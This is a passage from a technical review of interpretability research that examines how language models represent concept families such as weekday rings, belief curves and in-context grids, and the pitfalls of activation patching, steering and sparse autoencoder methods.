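Suppose we now patch the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, copying its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch transfers part of the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to h₂, which is normally silent. The result can therefore give the false impression that the network stores x along the patched direction.

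They found the same effect in GPT-2. In the test sentences, two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere together. John then hands something to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". The researchers looked for a direction that carries the order of the two names, and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name. Patching a direction inside the perceptron of layer 8 removed 46.7% of the preference. Patching all of that perceptron's hidden values, which include this direction, slightly strengthened the preference. When the researchers took out the part of the direction that has no effect on the next matrix's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They could even find such directions after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers.

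Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that this last test can reject a good direction. In the small network, h₃ is plainly the right direction, but removing the part of it that doesn't affect the output reduces the patch's effect to a fifth, so the output changes from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They also noted that the perceptron direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu's team objected that such a direction is unlikely to work for other facts.

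The objection weakens one of the tests, but not the comparison with the whole perceptron. If the perceptron normally carried the order of the names, replacing all of its values should have had some effect. The two groups also agree that the information is in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found a direction that changed the answer in 74.8% of cases and Wu and colleagues found one that did so in 70%.

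This kind of patch is safer in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it. A patch inside a perceptron can add a signal while the real signal bypasses the perceptron. Most interventions on concept families, including those on weekday rings, act on the residual stream, so dormant pathways are a smaller risk for them than for patches inside a single component.

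### Activations outside the natural range

Patching may produce an activation that no prompt would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is almost unavoidable when a patch replaces some coordinates and keeps others. Take two points on a circle of radius r, at (r, 0) and (0, r). A patch that combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. The same could happen on a weekday ring if a patch replaced only one of its two directions. The paper also tests three common methods, including patches based on SAEs and on distributed alignment search, and finds that all three produce activations with a different distribution from the natural ones.

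If an activation leaves its natural range only in directions that later layers ignore, leaving that range doesn't affect the output. In other cases, the unusual activation switches on a pathway that natural activations leave off, and the output may then seem to confirm the researcher's theory for the wrong reason. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to describe the model's normal computation, but it may not matter to one who only wants to change the output.

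At the centre of the weekday ring, for example, a model that calculated by rotation and one that looked up seven labels could both give odd answers, because such activations would not have occurred in training. Poor outputs on the straight path are therefore little evidence for either method. Following the curve reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Wurgaft and colleagues changed 64 components and kept the rest from the prompt, so an activation could combine the main components of Thursday with the remaining components of a question about Monday.

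Grant and colleagues propose training the patch with an extra penalty on activations that differ from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural range without making the patches less accurate. They describe the method as a first step. Even a perfectly natural activation could affect the answer only just before the model gives it.

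### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search maps parts of a network's activation to the variables of a particular algorithm to test whether the network carries out that algorithm. The mapping is usually linear, but a curved shape might seem to require a nonlinear one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any pairing of a network with an algorithm for its task can pass this test if the mapping is unrestricted. The theorem's assumptions include that the network solves the task, that different inputs always give different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it. An unrestricted mapping can then recover the exact input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select an activation that produces this answer. Because the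 mapping itself computes the answer, the test gives no information about how the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings on real networks. On the same task with two names, these mappings reached 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear mappings came close to that only for the fully trained model. They stress that their theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. But they measured accuracy on examples kept out of training, so a separate test set isn't enough to prevent a mapping from succeeding on a model that has learned nothing.

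Wurgaft and colleagues reply that fitting a curve to natural activations limits the mapping and helps exclude such empty solutions. This is convincing for the forward experiment, because a spline through seven averages is nonlinear but has little freedom, and the researchers fixed it before they looked at any intervention. The reverse experiment is more flexible. Each path has 320 adjustable numbers (ten points in 32 dimensions), while the weekday targets are 20 distributions over only eight outcomes. Several quite different paths may fit these targets about equally well, in which case the result depends partly on the starting line and the limits on the search.

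### What a convincing test of use would combine

No single intervention can exclude all these possibilities, but several together could. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model uses its ring of months to answer "How many months are there between July and September?" The researcher should change the residual stream at the word "July", in a layer before the model has computed an answer, so that the intervention changes the concept and later layers still have to compute the answer.

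The researcher should also test whether the shape predicts positions that were not used to fit it. For example, they could fit the ring without July, calculate July's position from the other months, and patch it in. If the model answers correctly, the ring's regular arrangement was enough to produce a working vector. Positions calculated from a ring with the months in the wrong order should fail, even though those patches change the same directions by similar amounts. In every test, the researcher should check that the patched activations resemble natural ones.

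Removing the ring from otherwise normal runs would test whether the model needs it. If the model does, it should do worse on questions about intervals but not on unrelated questions about July. If the model still answers the interval questions correctly, the researcher would have to look for another copy of the information before concluding that the model doesn't use the ring.

Even then, the model could be converting each position to a label and looking up the interval for that pair of labels. Ruling this out requires finding the attention heads or neurons that take the two months as input and working out from their weights how they combine the months. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for character counts, where it found heads that rotate one curve to line up with another. For the ring of months, the equivalent would be a head whose response on ordinary prompts depends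 on the angle between July and September, and whose errors predict the model's wrong answers.

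## Whether the points between members mean anything

The data fix the curve round the weekday ring at only seven points, the centroids, and an interpolation rule supplies the rest. Gupta and colleagues write the curve as σ(u), where u goes from 0 to 1 round the ring, and require only that

σ(d/7) = c(d), for d = 0, 1, …, 6

where c(d) is the centroid of day d. Between those values, σ follows whatever path a cubic spline needs to stay smooth. The continuous manifold assumption, which is the fifth premise, holds that σ(u) stands for a meaningful value of the concept at every u.

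Gupta and colleagues set two requirements for accepting that the points between members are meaningful. Real inputs have to produce activations between the centroids, and those activations have to affect later layers as an intermediate value would. The second requirement isn't enough alone, because models respond coherently even to points that no text produces. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a prompt with a blend of the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas", which corresponds to no token. When they asked whether the blend was red, Llama 3 8B's answer moved gradually from yes to no as the share of "bananas" grew. When they asked for its most common colour, the model answered green for the middle blends. Unripe bananas and some apples are green, so the model may have combined information about both fruits.

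### Late on Monday

The most obvious values between two weekdays are times of day. Engels and colleagues first described the days as clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the plain weekday names. The early version of each day lay nearer the day before, and the late version nearer the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

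Their evidence was a plot. They did not test comparison phrases unrelated to time, or intervene to see whether later layers use the shift. Gupta and colleagues did both in Llama 3.1 8B, using the original sentences that combine a clock time with a day. If the hours were evenly spaced around the ring, 11 p.m. would lie about 24° past noon. The measured shifts went in the expected direction but never exceeded 6.3°, in a plane where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Comparison phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the activations by similar amounts. The model did represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation among the centroids for different hours lay outside the weekday plane.

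A small shift could still matter if later layers amplified it. To check this, Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model predicted across 625 ways of writing a time. If the ring represented time, moving Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day should change the prediction by about 12 hours, but it changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then made a change of the same size outside the ring, along the direction that separates late phrases from early ones. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the method can detect an effect of time. Llama 3.1 8B represents and uses the hour, but not as a position between two weekdays.

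### Doubt between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The sentences varied across five degrees in how strongly they favoured one day over the other. The researchers read the activation at the final full stop.

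If the days lie on a perfect ring, the activation for a sentence evenly divided between two of them should be at an angle halfway between the two. If doubt moves the activation round the ring, it should lie on the arc between the days. If the model instead averages the two days' vectors, the activation should lie on the straight line between them, nearer the centre.

The activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the sentence became more balanced. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than in sentences that indicated only one day. For days two apart, the typical angle to the nearest day hardly changed, at 0.19 of the step between adjacent days compared with 0.22. Five other kinds of wording, including stated odds and percentages, gave the same pattern. The two groups of activations had to be examined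 separately because averaging a group near Monday with a group near Wednesday gives a point between them that no sentence produced.

This result is less clear for neighbouring days, where the two groups lie too close together to separate cleanly. These pairs matter most for the fifth premise because the arc between them contains no other day, whereas the arc from Monday to Wednesday passes through Tuesday. The sentences also describe doubt in words, and a model might represent its own uncertainty about a hard date calculation differently.

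### What ordinary text produces

Other concepts might occupy the gaps between weekdays, so Gupta and colleagues also looked for them in the 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday. In these excerpts, the context mostly moved the whole ring or changed its size, without turning it towards the gaps.

With the shared shift removed, activations for the same day scatter by 0.23 ring radii, while the midpoint between neighbouring days is 0.45 radii from each. If this scatter were normal and equal in all directions, about three activations in 1,000 would pass the midpoint towards a given neighbour.

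This test could have missed intermediate values expressed by words after the weekday. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night", and a model that processes text from left to right has not yet reached "night" when it processes "Monday". Gupta and colleagues measured the activation at the weekday because the ring shrinks at later tokens. The excerpts are still good evidence that the gaps are nearly empty for values that the preceding text could express.

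### Sensitivity around the ring

Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of discrete states in how later layers respond to small changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the residual stream contains stable regions, where small changes barely affect the output, separated by sharp boundaries. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE vectors don't have stable regions around them like those around real activations. Low sensitivity to small changes may therefore indicate that an activation resembles those that real text produces.

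To measure sensitivity, Gupta and colleagues changed the activation at the weekday in layer 2 and recorded the effect at the end of the sentence in layer 28. A tiny change δ in the first produces a change Jδ in the second, where J is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its overall size is

‖J‖ = √( Σ ‖J·eᵢ‖² )

where the sum runs over perpendicular directions eᵢ that span the activation space, 4,096 of them in Llama. The researchers calculated it at 56 positions round the ring and 17 distances from the centre. The resulting map had seven minima, one at each weekday. The low regions also extended outwards beyond the ring, which is why the paper calls them spokes.

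The differences in overall sensitivity are small, even though the map looks striking. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days. Mistral 7B has as many layers as Llama. GPT-2 XL has more, and the researchers read the effect there at layer 42.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
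| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the centroids' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

A model that distinguishes Monday from Tuesday must change its response somewhere along the path from one to the other, and the first row shows that most of this change happens between the days. The last row bears more directly on whether the points between days are unlike real activations. It shows a rise of 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and almost none in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies real activations, and that the high values might depend on how the spline fills the gaps.

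### Steering early and steering late

Moving along the ring has a large effect, but the output changes in steps. When Gupta and colleagues moved the layer-2 activation around the ring at constant speed, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. At layer 28 the output changed much more smoothly, as in the steering experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. Wurgaft's arithmetic questions showed the same difference when the named day was steered at layer 2 and the answer at layer 28.

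*Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) helps explain the difference. Shinkle and Heimersheim gradually changed an activation from one prompt into the activation from another in GPT-2 Large. For some pairs of prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, switched suddenly and then stayed nearly constant again. The switch was sharper when the changed activation passed through more layers. The sudden switch disappeared when they held the output of the perceptrons fixed, but not when they held the output of attention fixed. A response at layer 28 may therefore be smooth only because few layers remain.

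Steps at layer 2 also don't prove that there are seven discrete states. After "On Monday, she missed her train", the next words depend very little on the exact hour, so later layers might ignore small differences in a position that earlier layers represent continuously. Steps are not inevitable, since Shinkle and Heimersheim found prompt pairs for which the output changed steadily. The evidence lacks a comparison with a quantity known to be continuous, steered at the same layer and measured in the same way. Gupta and colleagues leave such quantities to future work.

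They tested a simpler explanation, that the steps come from the seven weekday words in the vocabulary. At the end of their sentences, those words had only 2.1% of the next-token probability, compared with 73.9% in the arithmetic questions. Excluding 14 weekday tokens from the output reduced the effect but left seven peaks. Random groups of 14 tokens showed the same pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were not weekday words. Their output vectors were no more similar to the weekdays' vectors than those of random tokens. The weekday words strengthen the steps but don't fully explain them.

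Points between the days still evoke weekdays. Appapogu and colleagues chose random points on their spline, nearly all of them between two centroids, and these points scored well in Gemma-3-27B. But a model that treats every point as the nearest day would score as well as one with a separate value for each point.

For weekdays, the empty gaps and the time-of-day intervention are the best evidence against the fifth premise, and the sensitivity map adds modest support. This evidence doesn't show that the circular order is an illusion, and it doesn't affect calendar sums, because Llama's method for them needs only distinguishable positions.

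### Belief curves

For some curves, a researcher can write a prompt for any value between two centroids. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533, 460, 689". After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100, the activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation instead gave a second curve.

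A position on the first curve corresponds to the model's estimate of the mean. To find the position for 325, a researcher can prompt the model with numbers drawn from a distribution with a mean of 325 and record the activation, whereas no known prompt puts an activation midway between Monday and Tuesday. Sarfati and colleagues steered the model from 300 towards 700. The output distribution kept roughly its natural width as its centre approached 500 when they steered along the curve, but became much too wide when they steered along a straight line.

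The model's response to a change in input also shows that an intermediate estimate is different from uncertainty between two values. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. The mean of its predictions adjusted quickly, but the predictions became more spread out, and the spread took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. The model did not move along the curve through a confident estimate of 500. This is reasonable, because an even mixture of the two distributions has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of about 224. Being unsure whether the mean is 300 or 700 shouldn't put the model at the same point on the curve as believing it is 500.

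Even here, interpolation has limits. Sarfati and colleagues predicted the activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding displacements along the two curves, but the results didn't match the real centroids. Smooth curves in two directions don't determine the surface between them. The experiments also covered only numbers and used activations from layers close to the output.

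### Families that could be continuous

As with the belief curves, text can express ages, temperatures and years between the usual members. The model might therefore represent these values continuously, but it might still store whole numbers as separate states. In Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, steering between centroids smoothly changed how the model described temperatures and named colours given as hexadecimal codes. Smooth answers don't establish that real inputs fall on the same path, as the blend of apples and bananas shows.

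Each of these families allows a direct test, with prompts for the intermediate values and a question whose answer depends on them.

| Family | Prompts for values between members | Question that depends on the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | "seven and a half", "nearly eight" | How many months until the eighth birthday? |
| Temperatures | "21.5 °C" | What is that in Fahrenheit? |
| Years | "March 1975", "October 1975" | How many months until 1976? |
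| Colours | Codes between those for red and orange | What is the colour called? |

A researcher would fit the curve without the intermediate prompts, then check whether the activations for those prompts fall on it, in the right order and at roughly the right distances. Unrelated phrases of the same length should produce much smaller shifts. The researcher would then move the activation for a plain "seven" towards the one for "eight" in an early layer and see whether the predicted number of months falls gradually. An equally large move off the curve would be the control. If the ages are continuous, sensitivity should also not dip regularly at the whole numbers.

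People remain "seven" until their eighth birthday, so the centroid for "seven" may represent an average age of about seven and a half. The point halfway to "eight" would then represent the eighth birthday rather than an age of seven and a half. Temperatures don't have this problem if people round to the nearest degree, because the centroid for 21 °C would then represent about 21 °C.

Uneven spacing can also come from how numbers are written. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the distances between numbers in six models with two predictions. The first used the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the second added a fixed amount when one number had more digits than the other. The second fitted better at the boundary between 9 and 10 in every layer of the main analysis, and the gap there was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average gap between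 neighbours. There was no such jump at 15, or at about 22 °C, where "cold" gives way to "hot". The temperature result fits a continuous scale, but it covers only the distances between tested values and doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. An age test should avoid the step from 9 to 10, or include it deliberately to measure the effect of the extra digit.

Other families are ordered but have no meaningful values between neighbours. A line of text can't contain 42.5 characters, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates with a curve of character counts, so a model can use a curve's geometry even if the values between members never occur. Ordered families don't always form simple curves. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports one-dimensional curves in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models when the quantity can be worked out from the token alone, and higher-dimensional or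 incoherent shapes when it requires information from several positions.

Countries and kinds of animal have no order to interpolate along. For this reason, Sarfati and colleagues would not expect the probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons to blend into one another. Points between the members could still mean something else. When concept vectors are computed as plain averages, the vector for "animal" lies among the vectors for its kinds, so a point between "bird" and "fish" might represent an animal of unspecified kind. A researcher could test this by comparing sentences that mention only "an animal" with sentences that hesitate between a bird and a fish. If both fall in the same region, we can't tell from position alone whether the model represents a broader category or doubt between two narrower ones.

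## Shapes that depend on the prompt

A family's shape can vary with the layer and the template. A language model can also build a new shape from a single prompt, using words that aren't related that way anywhere else, and this is a harder test of the sixth premise, that the shape holds across contexts. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed this in Llama 3.1 8B in *ICLR*, short for "in-context learning of representations". The first author is Core Francisco Park, not the Kiho Park who studied polytopes.

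### A grid that forms while the model reads

The researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk on the grid, moving one step up, down, left or right at a time, and gave the model only the list of words along the walk. They then averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens. Once the list was long enough, the first two principal components of these averages at layer 26 reproduced the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest. By about layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring.

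Two measures describe how well the vectors match the grid. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring pairs

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. The energy would also be zero if every word had the same vector, so Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words. They also use distance correlation, which compares the distance between two words' vectors with the number of steps between the words on the grid.

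For a small example, take four words in a row, apple – car – bird – water, which have three neighbouring pairs.

| Positions of apple, car, bird, water | Energy | Energy ÷ sum over all pairs | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order on a line: 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Scrambled on a line: 1, 3, 0, 2 | 17 | 0.85 | −0.80 |
| In order round a square with sides of 1 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

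The square has the same energy as the correct line because the pair "apple" and "water" doesn't count towards the energy. Distance correlation includes that pair, so it is lower for the square, where the two words are as close as neighbours despite being three steps apart in the row.

Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours. As the list grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it, perhaps by implicitly minimising the energy. They also moved the last word's activation to another word's position in the first two components. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, up from 17% without the change. Later layers therefore respond to these components but, as with swapping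 Monday for Thursday, this doesn't show that they use the distances between words.

### Copying pairs and averaging neighbours

A model can predict valid next words without representing the grid, because any two consecutive words in the list are neighbours on it. If "bird" has followed "apple" before, "bird" is a valid answer the next time "apple" comes up. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that Llama relies on this kind of copying. An induction circuit combines two types of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the next position. Induction heads use that information to find the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word, and make the model more likely to predict them.

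Park and colleagues had considered copying too, but rejected it because accuracy did not rise as it would if the model recalled every word after seeing it once or twice. This result rules out near-perfect recall, but not a copying circuit that needs more repetitions.

In Arditi's replication, accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut it to about 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 0.30. Switching off 32 other heads at random left it at about 0.85. The grid broke up without the previous-token heads but stayed clear without the induction heads, so a clear grid is not enough for good predictions.

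Previous-token heads may create the grid as a side effect. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix some of a neighbour's vector into each word's activation. Over many visits, the average vector for word i becomes roughly

e′ᵢ = eᵢ + the average of eⱼ over the neighbours of i

Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors, and PCA then showed a clear grid.

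The calculation is easiest to follow on a ring of 16 words, where the step multiplies a wave that completes k cycles around the ring by 1 + cos(k·360°/16). Random vectors start with about the same variance in every wave. After one step, the slowest waves have 3.7 times as much variance as before, and the fastest, which alternates from word to word, has none. The slowest waves trace the ring, as they do in the theory of word statistics.

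Arditi acknowledges that one round of mixing doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the list. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, give a fuller explanation for a simplified transformer. They assume that part of each layer's attention goes to a word's neighbours, in proportion to how often each neighbour occurs. They prove that the averages then settle as the list grows, and that each layer smooths them further. The energy falls without reaching zero because sharp patterns fade while the smooth ones that form the grid remain. The theory doesn't explain how the attention patterns arise, but the types it assumes cover more than 70% of the attention connections the researchers measured.

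In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks over a grid with walks over a ring of the same 16 words. When the mix was equal, Llama's activations held both shapes in separate subspaces. The researchers would expect copying to produce a single blend instead. Simulating neighbour averaging on the same mixed walks would test that expectation.

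They also patched the final activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. At layer 30 of 32, this transferred 99% of the preference for grid neighbours, and the model favoured these neighbours even when they had never appeared side by side in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt had 1,400 tokens and only 24 pairs of neighbours, so the model could have copied its answer from earlier pairs in that prompt. The patch would then have carried over the finished answer.

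In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from Gemma 2 27B. They gave each position on a hidden grid four words of similar meaning, and each step of the walk showed one of the four at random. They kept some pairs of words from neighbouring positions from appearing together. The model still favoured these unseen neighbours over words from elsewhere on the grid, though less strongly than neighbours it had seen together. Copying exact pairs can't explain this, but a looser form of copying might, because the words at each position were similar. If "bread" has followed "cat", a model could expect "bread" after "dog" without having a map of the grid.

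### Using the grid for another task

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use such a shape for anything besides continuing the list. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if it doesn't. The same grid could be deployable when the model predicts the next word and inert when it answers a question about positions. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that produced it.

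The researchers tested four open chat models from 2024 and 2025: OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The words lay on grids or lines of 16 or 25 positions. For each model and layout, they chose the walk length that gave the highest distance correlation.

The first test delayed the prediction. In one version, the walk was part of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. The models reliably gave a valid neighbour when they continued the walk but struggled after the delay, even with longer walks. The shapes were about equally clear in both versions, and if anything slightly clearer in the delayed one.

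A simple copying circuit, such as an induction head, would fail in the same way. It matches the current token to its earlier occurrences, and after the delay, the current token is a formatting token instead of the last word of the walk.

The second test required the models to use the words' positions on the grid. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it, and then a new word to apply the rule to. Words two rows apart never follow each other in the walk, so the models couldn't copy the answer from it. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right, both with this rule and with a one-row version.

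For the one-row rule, guessing any neighbour of the word would score 33% on the small grid, 31% on the larger grid and 52% to 53% on the lines. For the two-row rule, neighbours are always wrong, but a model could still score 33% on the small grid by guessing a word that the examples hadn't used. The grid's 16 words form eight pairs that are two rows apart, and the prompt's six examples use up six of those pairs. Apart from the word in the question, three words are left, and one of them is correct. A score of 40% is therefore weak evidence that the models used the grid at all.

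When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models passed 75% on the four-by-four grid, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The activations encoded the layout more clearly where the words appeared in the walk than where they reappeared in the examples. The models may therefore have failed partly because they did not carry the layout forward to the tokens where they needed it. Lepori and colleagues call the shapes largely inert. Their results show that the models could not use the shapes well, but they did not intervene on the activations, so they cannot rule out that the shapes had some effect.

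Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Many of these did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so their difficulty was in working out a usable layout from the walk. Telling the models the size of the grid helped but did not remove the errors. Newer systems have replaced all four, so these scores don't indicate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so they could not check whether the models encoded the grid.

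### How context moves familiar concepts

A prompt can also give new relations to a family that the model has already learned. Park and colleagues put the weekdays in a random order round a new ring and prompted Llama with pairs of neighbours from it. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first and switched to the new order as the list of pairs grew. At layer 21, the calendar ring remained in the first two components, as the sixth premise requires, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. By then the calendar ring no longer matched the model's answers, so someone who looked only at the first two components would have predicted them incorrectly.

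Ordinary contexts change concepts less drastically. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured such changes for about 1,000 English words, using 23 models from six model families. The models had between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters. A neutral prompt read "Thinking of the following concept:" and then gave the word. Five other prompts asked the model to think of the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The movement of word w is

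δ(w) = h(w, new prompt) − h(w, neutral prompt)

where h is the activation at the word. A movement shared by every member of a family leaves the shape as it was, so the shape changes only if the members move differently.

The words moved different distances and in different directions. PCA, which first subtracts the average movement, found no dominant direction in what remained, and the leading component held only 7% to 15% of the variance. But the words also shared much of their movement. The reported spread implies that a word's movement was typically about 38° to 50° from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would be nearly 90° apart.

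Part of the variation is related to word meaning. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. Concrete words moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words did, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. These correlations are modest and leave most of the variation unexplained.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the movements in one model, A, could help predict those in another, B. For a word w left out of the fit, their prediction was

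δ̂_B(w) = Σ s(w, v)·δ_B(v) / Σ |s(w, v)|

where v runs over the other words and s(w, v) is the cosine similarity between the movements of w and v in model A. Model A thus supplies only the weights, and the movements being averaged all come from model B. With weights from Qwen2.5 7B, the method predicted the size and direction of movements in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B consistently better than shuffled weights, whose predictions were close to useless.

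This is good evidence that the models share some of the structure, but both baselines in the test were random. Words with similar meanings probably move alike in every model, so weights from static word embeddings might do nearly as well. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had movements more similar to those in Qwen2.5 32B (r = 0.78). The correlation with model size was weaker (0.31) and not statistically significant.

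Context also affects the path that activations take from one token to the next. Hosseini and colleagues measured the angle between consecutive steps on this path, which is smaller when the path is straighter. When the prompt was a walk on a six-by-six grid of words, paths in the middle layers of Gemma 2 27B became straighter as the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's scores for valid neighbours, but this is based on only five walk lengths.

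The pattern was different when the prompt gave eight examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. The path straightened over the fixed text between question and answer, but not over the answer itself. So a geometric change that accompanies better predictions in one kind of prompt can be absent in another. The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the straightening helps the model predict.

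### What one averaged shape leaves out

The words Hu and colleagues studied were not a concept family, so it is unclear how much such movements would distort a ring or a tree. The distortion seems small for weekdays, because context mostly moved or resized the whole ring in Gupta and colleagues' web excerpts. The sixth premise therefore has good support for weekdays in ordinary text, but other families, such as kinds of animal, could be much less stable.

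Suppose a model groups snakes with mice and bears with cows when the prompt is about size, but groups snakes with bears and mice with cows when the prompt is about danger. If the two contrasts lie along perpendicular directions, averaging over both prompts gives a square that doesn't occur under either one, with snakes equally far from mice and bears.

A researcher can look for this problem by comparing the distances between members across contexts as well as templates. Even two samples of prompts from the same context will give slightly different shapes, so the comparison needs a baseline. One could split each context's prompts in half and check whether shapes differ more between contexts than between halves of the same context.

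Averaging would also hide most shapes that a model builds while reading. If a researcher repeated the weekday experiment with many random orders and averaged the activations, the new rings would largely cancel out and leave the calendar ring. Yet in each prompt, once the list was long enough, the model's answers would follow the new ring.

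## Finding families that nobody named in advance

Researchers chose nearly all the families described so far because they already knew how the members were related. This lets them check a ring of weekdays against the known order of the days, but families chosen this way are a poor sample of what a model has learned. Few people would publish a paper on a family whose centroids formed a shapeless cloud, so the literature might look much the same whether clear shapes were common or rare. To test the seventh premise, that such shapes cover enough of what the model knows, researchers have to search activations without starting from a list of families.

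Finding out what a model knows also requires such a search. A researcher who checks only the families they thought of learns whether the model represents those families as expected, but may miss a distinction in the model that nobody has named. An unnamed family has no known order or distances to compare with, so the researcher has to guess what its shape represents and then test the guess on new prompts.

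### Sparse autoencoders and irreducible features

The usual tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder. For an activation x, it computes

z = ReLU(E·x + b), x̂ = D·z + c

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, and each entry of z is the amount of one of them. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no amount is negative. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of z at zero, either through a penalty or by keeping only the k largest entries. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 vectors, mostly with 64 to 256 active at a time. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but label the vectors after training by reading the texts on which each one is active.

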